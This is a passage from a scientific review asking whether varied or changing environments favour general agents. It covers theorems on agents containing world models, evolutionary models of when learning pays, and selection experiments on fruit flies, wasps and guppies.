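At depth 2, the limit on the model's error is useless, because a guess of 0.5 can never be wrong by more than 0.5. At depth 101, the model is fairly accurate. Even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success must contain an accurate model if it maintains that success rate over very long sequences. Rare events are an exception. If a transition has a probability of one in a thousand, the limit at depth 101 and failure rate 0.1 is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability, so an agent can meet the standard while knowing almost nothing about a rare disaster.

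The definition requires competence at every goal up to the stated depth, which no real agent has, but the proof uses only a small subset of these goals. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their procedure for extracting a model from trained agents, using a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth and amount of training they tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the extracted model's accuracy. The model's average error was still low, and it shrank with depth at about the predicted rate.

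#### Immediate goals

By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent with only immediate goals can be optimal at every goal of reaching some state in the next step and still reveal nothing about how large any transition probability is. Suppose one action opens a door with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.8. The best policy is to use the first action, and it would be the same if the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1, so the agent only needs to know which action is better. Reflexes and many classification systems could be like this, and they can be very good at what they do.

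#### Changing goals and changing environments

Richens and colleagues also conclude from their two results that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. A fixed table of transition probabilities usually doesn't show which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. For example, an agent can pursue any goal without knowing whether a barometer's needle causes storms, until people start pushing the needle.

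### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026) proves in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that an agent that sometimes chooses at random must still have learned its environment if its failure rate is below one half. The proof breaks down at one half, because an agent can then toss a coin for every either-or goal, and its choices reveal nothing about the environment. Randomness also loosens the limit on the error when the environment's probabilities are estimated from the agent's choices. For a probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and 50 attempts, the error is at most about 0.12, compared with 0.07 for a deterministic agent.

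Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. The observer can offer the agent a choice between one success and s failures in a row. If the success probability is 0.2, seven failures in a row are slightly more likely than one success (0.21), but eight are less likely (0.17). A perfect agent therefore changes its choice between seven and eight failures, from which the observer can infer that the probability is between about 0.19 and 0.20. The number of goals in this version of the proof grows only in proportion to their depth.

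Cifuentes's extension to partial observability, where the agent can't fully see the state it is in, is harder to interpret because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the true states and have no deadline, so an agent can do as well as possible by choosing its first action correctly and then moving at random. It may reach a goal without ever finding out. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent that sees the same thing everywhere could be optimal without knowing anything about its environment. He also suspects that a penalty for slowness could make the result false. The agent described is strange enough that the result adds little to the case for world models in ordinary, partly hidden environments.

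### What an agent must remember

In all these theorems the agent knows which goal or shift it faces, whereas an animal in a new valley usually has to find out. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that is placed in one of several environments without being told which one. The paper proves that if two environments require different actions in the same state, and every good policy is likely to pass through that state, then a near-optimal agent's memory must differ between the two environments when it gets there. The agent's current observation is the same in both, so only its memory can lead it to act differently.

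They illustrate this with ForkWorld, a corridor that ends in a fork. The agent is told whether its goal is at the end of the upper or the lower arm, but in half of the episodes the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. An agent that picked an arm at random would succeed half the time. A trained network without memory succeeded only 19 per cent of the time, because the two versions of the controls pushed its training in opposite directions and it often failed to settle on an arm. Networks with memory succeeded 75 to 88 per cent of the time. When such a network first reached the fork, its internal state contained no information about whether the controls were swapped. After it had tried an arm and come back, a simple classifier could identify the version from its internal state at least 97 per cent of the time.

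Yamin and colleagues also prove that an agent's memory can contain a model of the local transition probabilities. They assume something close to this conclusion, because the memory must support accurate estimates of each action's value for a set of test goals, and each of these values is itself a prediction about the next state.

Their experiment shows that an agent may need little to handle a changing environment. The agent has to remember only whether the controls are swapped. The network with the highest score, 88 per cent, had as its only memory a record of its last few steps, though its lead over the others was within the variation between training runs. A specialised solution can therefore deal with change between episodes if it has an easy test for which version of the environment it faces and a stored routine for each.

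### When a generalist loses nothing

A model that serves many tasks may be worse at each of them than a specialist. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) gives an exact condition under which it loses nothing. The paper considers a language model that predicts the next token (roughly, the next word) of a text. The text depends on the state of the world, and the model may treat several states as the same. Some loss is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable, and any loss added by merging states is called excess loss. Dalla Riva proves that excess loss is zero exactly when the model distinguishes every pair of states that lead to different predictions somewhere in training.

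The generalist's overall excess loss is a weighted average of its excess loss on each task, and no task's excess can be negative. If the average is zero, the excess on every task in the mixture must also be zero. Specialists can't go below zero either, so a generalist with no excess loss matches even the best specialist on each task.

Suppose a model completes medical notes about children and adults, each with either a bacterial or a viral infection. One task is to predict the name of the drug, which depends only on the infection, and another is to predict the dose, which depends only on age. A specialist in either task needs only two categories of patient, while a generalist that does both needs four to match the specialists. With only three, the generalist must merge at least two kinds of patient and do worse on at least one task, even though three categories are more than either specialist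 needs.

Dalla Riva also proves that adding tasks can only split categories further, so the generalist needs at least as much capacity as any of the specialists. The extra capacity may be modest. For example, ten tasks that each depend on a different yes-or-no feature create 1,024 categories, but a model can represent them with ten bits. The result therefore supports Goldfeder and colleagues' case for specialisation only where capacity is scarce.

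The result also describes the best possible use of a given set of categories, which training may not find. It applies only to the training mixture. If two states never led to different text in training, a model can be perfect in training and still confuse them in use. In-context learning, which means adapting to information supplied during use without changing the network's weights, can't fix this if the network gives the same predictions for both states after every possible prompt.

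### Storing answers or working them out

None of these results determines whether an agent stores its answers or computes them when it needs them. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* argues that varied tasks favour computing answers, because training has to spread its effort over every situation the system might meet.

The number of situations can grow quickly. If the right action depends on k yes-or-no features, a table that stores one of two actions for every combination needs 2^k entries.

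| Features (k) | Entries in the table | Storage at one bit per entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 128 bytes |
| 20 | about 1 million | 131 kilobytes |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 137 gigabytes |
| 60 | about 1.2 billion billion | 144 petabytes |

The table for 40 features would fit on an ordinary hard disk, but filling it in means visiting every combination of features. A simulator that tried a million combinations per second would take about 13 days to visit each one once. With 60 features, it would take about 36,500 years. An animal that learns from its own experience would encounter only a tiny fraction of the combinations in either case.

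Compact rules can avoid this growth. If only three of the 40 features matter, eight entries are enough. If each feature adds a fixed amount for or against an action, the system needs only 40 weights and a threshold. If the features fall into four groups of ten, and each group controls a separate part of the response, four tables of 1,024 entries each are enough. In all these cases the answers are related, so a system can learn some of them and fill in the rest without training on every situation.

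A compact rule can be hard to find. Suppose each case is described by yes-or-no features, and the right action depends on whether the number of yeses is odd or even. The rule fits in one sentence, but changing any single feature reverses the right action. A learner that copies its action from the most similar case it remembers will be wrong whenever that case differs in just one feature.

A weighted sum can cover a trillion situations without planning, so a huge number of situations doesn't by itself make computing answers at run time the better option. Searching for an answer is most useful when candidates are easy to test but no short rule leads directly to a good one, as in a maze or a chess position. Searching also takes time on every use, so an animal that must dodge a predator in a tenth of a second may do better with a stored response that is slightly wrong.

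### Whether hard tasks require general agents

Richens and colleagues say their theorem rules out any "model-free" path to general agents, meaning one that avoids learning a world model. They contrast it with the view of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise without internal representations. The theorem is strong evidence against Brooks's view, at least for agents that pursue long sequences of goals. But it shows only that the agent's choices contain information about the world, and an enormous table listing an action for every goal and history would contain that information too. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan.

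In their paper, "general" also has a narrow meaning, which is competence at many goals within one fixed environment. A controller that could bring a small chemical plant into any of its 20 states, in any order, would count as general even if it could do nothing outside the plant. By this report's definition, it would be a specialised solution.

The greater difficulty for the claim about hard problems is that the theorems assume competence at many goals or under many conditions, whereas a hard task may have only one goal. In an environment with 20 states and five actions, a policy that pursues one goal and depends only on the current state is a list of 20 choices, however hard the goal is to achieve. The list contains at most about 46 bits of information, far too little to specify the environment's 1,900 independent transition probabilities.

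Probably the best way to connect the theorems to the claim is to argue that hard tasks contain many smaller goals. Running a company for a year, for example, involves thousands of choices between uncertain alternatives, much like the robot's choice between repairing the machine and finding an engineer. This argument is plausible, but it depends on how varied the task is. An extremely hard task can require the same few kinds of choice again and again, and then the agent needs an accurate model of only a small part of its environment.

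A perfect world model isn't general intelligence. AlphaZero had the rules of chess, which predict exactly how any move changes the board, but it couldn't drive a car. Knowing the rules doesn't make someone a good player either. Richens and colleagues say that an accurate model is in principle enough to find good policies for any well-defined objective, but finding them can take far more computation than any agent has.

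Richens and colleagues also suggest that simple navigation tasks could explain how abilities such as causal reasoning and imagination evolved, without special pressures such as unpredictable food or complex social life. This claim goes beyond the theorem. An animal that had to succeed at long sequences of varied goals on its first attempt would need a world model, but that doesn't show that any of our ancestors faced such pressure, or that selection could produce a world model whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Richens and colleagues also argue that training an agent to generalise widely in the real world is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of it, and possibly much harder. If so, we have good reason to expect selection to produce a specialised solution whenever one is good enough.

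## Models of when learning pays in a changing environment

Biologists have used mathematical models and simulations to work out when a changing environment favours animals that learn. Most of these models compare strategies that differ in a single trait, such as which food an animal prefers. The favoured strategy is the one whose lineage grows fastest over many generations.

### Growth over many generations

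Lineages grow by multiplication. If each member of a lineage leaves 1.6 offspring in one generation and 0.4 in the next, the lineage shrinks to 0.64 of its original size, even though the average of 1.6 and 0.4 is exactly 1. Its growth per generation is the number that gives 0.64 when multiplied by itself, which is 0.8. This is the geometric mean. For offspring numbers w₁, w₂, … wₙ over n generations, it is

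(w₁ × w₂ × … × wₙ)^(1/n).

Bad generations therefore count for more than they do in an ordinary average, and a single generation with no offspring ends the lineage, however well earlier generations did.

Suppose a specialist leaves 1.6 offspring in habitat A and 0.4 in habitat B, while a learner, which has to find out where it is, leaves 1.1 in both. If A occurs in a fraction p of generations, the specialist's lineage grows by an average factor of 1.6^p × 0.4^(1−p) per generation. It outgrows the learner's only if p is more than about 0.73.

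| Share of generations in A | Specialist's average offspring | Specialist's growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 65% | 1.18 | 0.98 |
| 70% | 1.24 | 1.06 |
| 75% | 1.30 | 1.13 |
| 80% | 1.36 | 1.21 |

At 65 per cent, the specialist has more offspring on average than the learner, but after 100 generations its lineage has shrunk to about a fifth of its original size. Over the same period, the learner's lineage would grow to almost 14,000 times its original size if nothing limited its growth.

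The geometric mean matters here because the whole population lives in the same habitat in each generation. If every generation were spread over both habitats, good and bad results would average out within it, and the specialist would need only about 58 per cent of its offspring to land in A.

The model can also include a tolerant type that learns nothing and leaves 1.15 offspring in both habitats, perhaps because its gut can digest the food in either. It beats the learner in every generation, and it beats the specialist unless A occurs in more than about 76 per cent of generations. So change alone doesn't favour learning. If an animal born knowing its habitat could leave 1.6 offspring in both, then the time and mistakes of learning reduce the learner's offspring by 0.5, and the learner would beat the tolerant type only if this loss fell below 0.45.

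Biologists call the tolerant type's strategy *bet-hedging*, which means accepting lower average success in return for smaller losses in bad conditions. A lineage can also hedge by varying its offspring. If half are specialists for A and half for B, the lineage leaves an average of 1.0 offspring per parent in every generation. This prevents the decline of 20 per cent per generation that either kind of specialist would suffer alone when the habitats are equally common, and it doesn't require any individual to learn.

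### The stability of the best action and the reliability of experience

The behavioural ecologist David Stephens (1991), in *Change, Regularity, and Value in the Evolution of Animal Learning*, modelled how change between generations and change within a lifetime together affect the value of learning. Animals don't need to learn an action that is always best, because they can inherit it, and they have nothing useful to learn if past experience doesn't help predict later conditions. According to *On the Evolution of Learning* (Bergman and Feldman, 1994), Stephens concluded that learning is advantageous for events that change between generations but are regular within one.

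Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, developed a version that is easier to test. Its two quantities are the fixity of the best action, which is how often the same action is best across generations, and the reliability of experience, which is how often an individual's experience indicates the best action.

Suppose an insect has to lay its eggs on one of two plants, and the first plant is better in 70 per cent of generations. An insect that samples both plants and follows its experience does better than one that always uses the first plant if that experience is right 80 per cent of the time, but worse if it is right only 65 per cent of the time. If the two possible mistakes are equally harmful and learning itself does no harm, learning is the better strategy exactly when reliability (how often experience is right) exceeds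 fixity (how often the first plant is better).

The result would be the same for a cleverer learner that combined its experience with knowledge of the long-run odds. With a reliability of 0.65, there is still about a 56 per cent chance that the first plant is better after an experience that favours the second, so the best response is to ignore the experience.

But learning usually requires an animal to give something up. Eliassen, Jørgensen and colleagues (2009) write in *Quantifying the Adaptive Value of Learning in Foraging Behavior* that the value of information depends on how useful it is and what the animal loses by collecting it. Dunlap and Stephens (2016), in *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning*, add that predictions should include lost opportunities, such as the food an animal could have eaten while exploring. If these losses are as harmful as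 five extra mistakes in every hundred decisions, reliability has to exceed fixity by 0.05 for learning to be worthwhile.

The model shows that a changing environment can make learning more valuable, through low fixity, or less valuable, through low reliability. A chaotic environment may have both. Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009), in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, reports that fixity and reliability also interacted in experiments on fruit flies.

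### Change that is too slow or too fast

Fixity doesn't measure how quickly the best action changes. It is one half whether the best action switches every generation or once every thousand generations. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) point out in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* that the meaning of "change" varies markedly between models.

When the environment changes slowly, natural selection can keep up. Suppose that after a switch only one animal in 10,000 has the right inherited preference, but animals with it leave 10 per cent more offspring. They become the majority after about 97 generations. If the best action switches every thousand generations, then for about 90 per cent of the time most animals have the right preference without having to learn it. If it switches every 50 generations, the right preference is still rare when the next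 switch comes, and learning is much more likely to bring a net benefit.

When the environment changes very fast, experience goes out of date. Suppose the better of two foods has a fixed chance of switching each day. If that chance is 1 per cent, what an animal learned ten days ago is still right about 91 per cent of the time. If the chance is 20 per cent, what it learned is right barely more than half the time. The animal could keep checking, but checking takes time, and eating both foods may be better. *The form of uncertainty affects selection for social learning* notes that change that is too quick also selects against social learning, because the behaviour animals copy from others is outdated.

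Accurate knowledge of the present can even be a disadvantage. *Choosing Fitness-Enhancing Innovations Can Be Detrimental under Fluctuating Environments* describes agents that predict the results of their actions in the current environment very well, yet lose to less accurate competitors. The more accurate agents adapt so closely to current conditions that they fail to track the environment's long-term average. They might have avoided this if they could also predict when conditions would change, so the result counts against accuracy about only the present more than against intelligence in general.

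Kozielska and Weissing (2024) simulated the evolution of a learning mechanism in more detail in *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*. Each of the 1,000 simulated animals had a ten-node neural network that predicted a food's quality from a cue such as its colour. The animals spent the first part of their lives learning and the rest choosing among five foods at a time. Those that gathered more energy had more offspring, which inherited the parent's original network but nothing the parent had learned. The cue that signalled the best food shifted every one, ten or 100 generations.

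In these simulations, efficient learning evolved readily, but it was less likely to evolve when the environment was nearly constant or lives were short. Once learning had evolved, the speed and size of environmental change had little effect on how long the animals spent learning or how well they performed afterwards. Lifespan mattered more, since shorter-lived animals evolved to learn in fewer episodes, with larger adjustments in each. The simulations cover only slow change, because the environment never changed within a lifetime.

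### Speed and predictability together

In *Evolutionary tipping points in the capacity to adapt to environmental change*, Botero, Weissing and colleagues (2015) simulated competition between fixed behaviour, plasticity and bet-hedging. Temperature rose and fell in a regular cycle, which could be shorter than a lifetime or last for many generations. Each individual had insulation, such as a thick or thin coat, and lost fitness when the insulation didn't match the temperature. Before each change, individuals received a cue to the new temperature, which could be anywhere from uninformative to perfectly accurate. They could inherit a fixed degree of insulation or a rule for adjusting it to the cue, but adjustable insulation carried a fitness penalty.

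Botero and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each combination of speed and predictability. Each simulation had 5,000 individuals and ran for 50,000 generations. The outcomes were very consistent.

| Strategy that evolved | Conditions | What individuals did |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible plasticity | Fast, predictable change | Adjusted their insulation throughout life |
| Irreversible plasticity | Slower, predictable change | Adjusted it once while developing |
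| Conservative bet-hedging | Very fast, unpredictable change | All had the same intermediate insulation |
| Diversifying bet-hedging | Somewhat slower, unpredictable change | Had heavy or light insulation at random |
| Adaptive tracking | Very slow, unpredictable change | Had fixed insulation, which evolved over the generations |

Whether individuals could anticipate the temperature mattered more than whether it followed a regular cycle or varied at random. When plasticity reduced fitness more, it evolved only where the cues were more accurate.

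#### What happens when the regime shifts

Botero and colleagues then changed the speed or predictability of the cycle and let population size depend on how well individuals coped. Populations usually survived even large changes if the same kind of strategy remained suitable, but often collapsed if the new conditions required a different kind. In one case, predictability fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this moved the population from conditions that favour reversible plasticity to conditions that favour bet-hedging. The population shrank at once, and most such populations died out before the necessary mutations appeared.

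Part of the reason is that fast, unpredictable conditions are dangerous for any population. But extinction was also more likely than usual when bet-hedgers moved into more predictable conditions, where plasticity was the best solution. Populations often could not evolve plasticity in time because several genes had to change together, and many of the mutations that could lead to it were harmful without the others. Moving between reversible and irreversible plasticity was much safer because it took only simple genetic changes.

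Selection across many different environments can produce a broad rule even if each generation experiences only one. In the simulations in *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against*, the environment changed every generation, so no individual experienced more than one. Within each environment, selection acted against plasticity because plasticity reduced fitness. Populations still evolved plastic responses that fitted the whole range of environments they had experienced, but not environments outside that range.

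### Lifetimes that are too short for learning

The plastic individuals in Botero and colleagues' model inherited a rule for which coat suited which temperature. Lange and Sprekeler studied agents that have to learn from experience. Their simplest task is a repeated choice between two slot-machine arms, with a fixed number of pulls representing a lifetime. The safe arm always pays 0. The risky arm's average payment differs from one lifetime to the next, with a mean of −1 across all lifetimes. Within a lifetime, individual payments vary around that lifetime's average, so an agent may need many pulls to estimate it.

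The best policy is to pull the risky arm n times, where n may be zero, and then choose the arm that looks better. Each exploratory pull loses 1 on average, and an agent with a lifetime of T pulls can use what it has learned only in the remaining T − n.

Suppose the risky arm's average varies between lifetimes with a standard deviation of 1, and one pull reveals it. The risky arm is then better in about 16 per cent of lifetimes, and knowing which arm is better adds an average of about 0.083 per pull. In a lifetime of 100 pulls, the exploratory pull loses an average of 1 and the agent gains about 8.2 from the other 99, so it should explore. In a lifetime of ten pulls, the agent would gain only about 0.75 from the other nine, so it should always use the safe arm. Exploring breaks even at about 13 pulls.

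If the risky arm's average varies between lifetimes with a standard deviation of 5, it is the better arm in about 42 per cent of them. An agent that knew the better arm from birth would gain about 153 over 100 pulls. But if individual rewards vary around their average with a standard deviation of 100, no amount of exploration gains back what it loses within 100 pulls, so the agent should never try the risky arm.

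Lange and Sprekeler trained networks on this task, and most behaved as the mathematics predicts. They also trained 1,000 networks near the boundary between exploring and always choosing the safe arm, where learning was slightly better, and these results matter for the reachability reading. Some of the networks learned to explore, while others settled on never exploring. The networks differed only in their random starting points, so training can end with a fixed routine even when a learner would do better.

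In a second task, agents moved around a six-by-six grid. A small reward was always in the same place, a medium one was in one of five places, and a large one was in one of 11. Agents trained with short lifetimes repeatedly walked straight to the small reward. Those with longer lifetimes first searched for the medium reward, and those with the longest searched for the large one. Agents did worse when tested with a different lifetime from the one they had trained with, so their ways of learning were specialised to that lifetime.

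Conditions stayed the same within each lifetime in both tasks. Lange and Sprekeler suspect that in a changing environment, how long conditions last would have a similar effect to lifespan. If so, a hard problem would favour learning only when it stayed the same long enough to be solved.

### Goals that vary in a modular way

How conditions change may also affect a solution's structure. In *Spontaneous Evolution of Modularity and Network Motifs*, Kashtan and Alon (2005) evolved small logic circuits and neural networks to perform a task that alternated between two versions. One neural network, for example, had to detect certain patterns on the left and right sides of a tiny image. In the first version, it had to output whether both sides contained a pattern, and in the second, whether either side did. The two versions share the same subtasks and differ only in how they combine the results.

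With a single fixed goal, the networks evolved to perform the task but had no clear parts. When the goal alternated every few rounds of selection, they evolved one module for each side of the image and a small final part that combined the two results. After a switch, only the final part had to change, so the population adapted quickly.

This finding suggests that a changing environment can produce reusable parts, which a more general system could combine in new ways. The finding may be fragile, however. A later attempt to repeat the neural-network experiment with a simpler selection method produced tangled networks under both fixed and alternating goals. This may be because repeatedly switching between the same two goals can favour a tangled network that happens to make that switch easily. A better test would use a new combination of the subtasks each time.

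Change may not be necessary for modularity either. In 2013, Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson found that networks evolved under a fixed goal became modular if selection penalised each connection, and that these networks then adapted faster to a new goal. In both sets of experiments, networks adapted through selection between generations. A finished network could perform only its current task, so it was still a specialised solution, though selection could easily modify it.

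### The environmental complexity thesis

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith generalised the idea behind many of these models in *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature* (1996). According to his environmental complexity thesis, the function of cognition is to help an agent deal with environmental complexity. By complexity he means variety, so even a harsh desert is not complex in this respect if it is equally hot and dry every day.

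One objection is that organisms without cognition deal with the same complexity. Grass survives the same seasons, droughts and storms as the mice in its meadow, because it can regrow from its base and its seeds can lie dormant until it rains. Like the tolerant type, it copes with change without having to know about it.

Godfrey-Smith can reply that the thesis is about what cognition is for where it exists, and doesn't imply that complexity always produces it. He adds conditions much like those in Stephens's model. The variation has to affect the organism, and the conditions that matter have to be stably related to signals the organism can observe. A mouse benefits from detecting an owl because owls are sometimes present and certain sounds reliably indicate them.

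This reply is convincing, but it makes the thesis much less useful for predicting general intelligence from hard problems. If complexity is only one of several conditions, we have to know the drawbacks of cognition, the signals and the available alternatives before we can say whether cognition will evolve. The biologist Richard Lewontin stressed that organisms partly make their own environments, which suggests a further difficulty. Much of the complexity people face comes from other people, so intelligence may be a cause of complexity as well as a response to it.

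### From plasticity to general intelligence

All the models specify in advance what can vary. Botero and colleagues' individuals can change only their insulation, and the learner in the two-habitat example only needs to tell A from B. In Kozielska and Weissing's networks, learning can adjust four connections and can improve only the prediction of food quality from a cue. An animal could have this kind of plasticity in many traits and still be unable to cope with a new type of problem.

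Learning can also be specialised. In *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, Dunlap and Stephens (2014) model why animals learn some things more easily than others, and test the model on flies. A species that often needs to learn which smells are dangerous, but seldom which colours are, may evolve to learn mainly about smells.

A changing environment could still favour a general learner if many traits had to change. In Botero and colleagues' simulations, developing a plastic trait reduces the payoff by 0.02, where the maximum is 1. If ten traits each needed their own mechanism and these reductions added up, the total would be 0.2. One mechanism that served all ten equally well and reduced the payoff by 0.1 would be better. But a shared mechanism might learn each thing more slowly, and Lange and Sprekeler show how harmful slow learning can be in a short life. None of these models includes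 selection between many narrow learning mechanisms and one broad one, so we can't use them to determine which selection would favour.

Selection cannot have produced a narrow mechanism for a type of problem that has never occurred, which seems to be the strongest reason to prefer a broad one. But selection also cannot favour the ability to solve such a problem before it arises. A general learner would have to evolve because it was already useful for familiar problems, or because new ones arose often enough over many generations to favour generality.

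## Selection experiments with flies, fish and microbes

In the models, selection favours learning when the best action changes from one generation to the next but early experience reliably shows what it is. *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies* (Mery and Kawecki, 2002) describes an experiment that created these conditions in the laboratory. Earlier researchers had produced better learners by breeding only from the animals that scored best on learning, regardless of what else the animals lost. Mery and Kawecki selected for learning only indirectly, through the number of eggs a fly laid in the right place, so better learning could spread only if its benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

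### Fruit flies that learn where to lay their eggs

*Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery, 2003) describes an experiment in which, every generation, 150 adult flies from each of eight populations could lay eggs on orange or pineapple jelly. For the first three hours, one of the jellies contained quinine, a bitter substance that flies avoid. For the next six hours, the flies had fresh jelly without quinine. The next generation came only from eggs laid in the last three hours on the fruit that had not contained quinine. The quinine was in the pineapple in one generation and in the orange in the next, so an inherited preference for either fruit helped only in alternate generations. Eight control populations went through the same alternation but never encountered quinine.

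At the start of the experiment, the quinine had no detectable effect on where the flies later laid their eggs. From about generation 15, the selected flies consistently avoided the fruit that had contained quinine. The control flies, which had no experience to learn from, did not evolve this ability, even though the best action changed just as often for them.

The improvement carried over to apple and tomato jelly, which the selected flies had never encountered. Mery also reports, from unpublished data, that they learned better when trained with a sugar reward. The selected flies changed their behaviour after a single 45-minute exposure to quinine, whereas the control flies needed 135 to 225 minutes. With enough training, the control flies did equally well, but they forgot within two hours, while the selected flies still remembered after three. So selection made the flies learn faster and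 remember longer, but didn't give them a new ability.

Learning brought a modest benefit. Untrained flies laid about 58 per cent of their eggs on orange. Because the right fruit alternated between generations, 58 per cent of the eggs were in the right place in one generation and 42 per cent in the next, a geometric mean of about 49 per cent, and no fixed preference could have done better than 50 per cent. Mery estimates that by generation 23 learning gave the selected flies a 15 per cent advantage in geometric mean fitness, other things being equal, which corresponds to about 57 per cent of eggs in the right place.

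#### When the best action never changes

Mery also selected flies for laying on the same fruit in every generation, and gave only some populations the lesson with quinine first. Those populations evolved better learning, although the ones selected for orange showed it clearly only at generation 46. If learning were useful only when the best action changes, it should not have evolved in any of the populations.

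This probably happened because the ideal fixed preference was hard to reach. After 23 generations of selection for orange without the lesson, flies laid 72 per cent of their eggs on orange, up from 58 per cent. Selection for pineapple without the lesson raised the share on pineapple only from 42 to 47 per cent. Learning can help as long as an inherited preference leaves so many eggs in the wrong place. This complicates the reachability reading, because selection can produce learning when it fails to reach a simpler solution that would have been better.

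The lesson also affected the inherited preference. Untrained flies from populations selected for pineapple with the lesson preferred pineapple more strongly than those from populations selected without it, but in the populations selected for orange, the lesson led to a weaker preference for orange. Mery suggests that when flies already prefer the right fruit, learning can hide inherited differences among them, which weakens selection on the preference. When flies prefer the wrong fruit, learning can magnify the differences, because those with the weakest preference are the easiest to teach.

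These results are less certain than those from the alternating experiment. The flies selected for pineapple responded strongly when Mery trained them to avoid pineapple but only briefly when he trained them to avoid orange, even though their ancestors had only been trained to avoid orange. An accidental insecticide poisoning at generation 27 also wiped out 14 of the 39 populations.

#### When experience is unreliable

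Dunlap and Stephens tested their model in 2009 by keeping fly populations for 30 generations under different combinations of fixity and reliability. Some patterns of change favoured learning and others selected against it. This is better evidence about the effect of change than Mery and Kawecki's experiment, in which quinine was always a reliable cue.

Their 2014 experiment, which *Origins of Knowledge* cites in a review of what young animals bring to learning, paired quinine with colours or smells. After 40 generations, populations for which smell had been a reliable guide and colour an unreliable one were better at learning about smells and worse at learning about colours. The result was reversed when colour had been the reliable guide, so selection for learning had made the flies' learning more specialised. However, the experiment doesn't show that narrow learning usually works better,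 because it put broad learners at a disadvantage by including an unreliable cue that led flies to make mistakes if they learned about it.

### What learning costs

Mery and Kawecki (2003), in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, tested whether flies selected for learning ability had become worse in other ways. After 37 generations, they put ten eggs from a selected or control population into a vial with ten eggs from a standard laboratory strain, and varied the amount of yeast the larvae had to eat. Selected and control larvae competed equally well with 125 milligrams of yeast, but the selected larvae did worse with 50 or 25 milligrams. Crossing populations within each group did not change this result, so inbreeding was not the cause. Larvae have this disadvantage whether or not they ever use their ability to learn as adults.

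Using the ability to learn can also reduce egg production. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, trained flies for 24 days, changing each day which fruit they had to avoid. From about the twelfth day, trained flies from the selected populations laid progressively fewer eggs than their untrained counterparts. Training did not have this effect on the control flies, which hardly learned. In the last six days, the selected populations that still learned best had lost the most egg production, with a correlation of −0.93 across the five populations.

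When Mery and Kawecki analysed those five populations one by one, only two showed a clear decline, and the cause is uncertain. Learning may have used energy that the flies needed for eggs, or flies that remembered bad experiences with both fruits may have held back their eggs. In the second case, the decline came partly from learning to avoid both fruits, and it would matter most to an animal whose environment changes several times in its life.

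Selection for other traits can also reduce learning. Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that early in life, flies from long-lived populations learned almost 40 per cent less well than others, though the difference disappeared with age. Fly populations that adapted to poor food also evolved weaker learning, according to *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008).

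*The quick are the dead*, a study of pheasants, reviews further drawbacks in other animals. Flies selected for better long-term memory were less able to withstand drying out. Male nematode worms from populations selected for learning about smells were less active and survived less well, but sired more offspring, so the overall effect on their fitness is unclear. The study itself found that pheasants that were slow to reverse a learned association survived longer in the wild. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that quicker adaptation may not always be better.

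The disadvantages of better learning can be very small. *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning* describes an experiment in which researchers selected parasitic wasps for remembering whether they had found hosts on a yellow or a blue background. Learning improved within ten generations in all four selected populations. *What are the costs of learning* compared selected wasps with controls and found no difference in lifespan, fat reserves or number of offspring. But learning gradually returned to its original level after selection stopped, which suggests a small disadvantage that those measurements missed.

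Learning can also decline when animals have less use for it. Brian Hollis and Kawecki forced male flies into monogamy so that they could not compete for mates, and after a few dozen generations the flies had become worse at learning (The New York Times, 2014). Males normally fight off rivals and choose among females, so some of the value of their learning may come from dealing with other flies rather than with the physical environment.

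Selection for better performance doesn't always improve learning. In 2025, *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory* reported that selection changed how flies climbed but not how well they learned or remembered. An animal's maze score depends on how it moves as well as what it knows, so selecting on that score may favour traits other than learning.

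### Guppies with larger brains

*Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes how Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues selected guppies, small tropical fish, for large or small brains relative to their body size. The researchers started with three groups of 75 breeding pairs. They could weigh a brain only after killing the fish, so they let each pair breed first. They then bred the next generation from the offspring of the parents with the largest or smallest brains for their length. This produced three large-brained and three small-brained lines.

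Brain size responded quickly to selection. The lines differed by 9 per cent after two generations, according to *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*. By the fifth generation, they differed by 15.4 per cent in brain size and 11.9 per cent in number of neurons, according to *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning*.

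Large-brained female guppies did better than small-brained ones in a numerical learning task. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) found in *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning* that large-brained males were faster to learn the way through a maze to a female. But large-brained guppies had smaller guts and fewer offspring, although the females survived better among predators. Whether a larger brain is an advantage overall therefore depends on the environment, and guppies with smaller brains may do better in a pond without predators.

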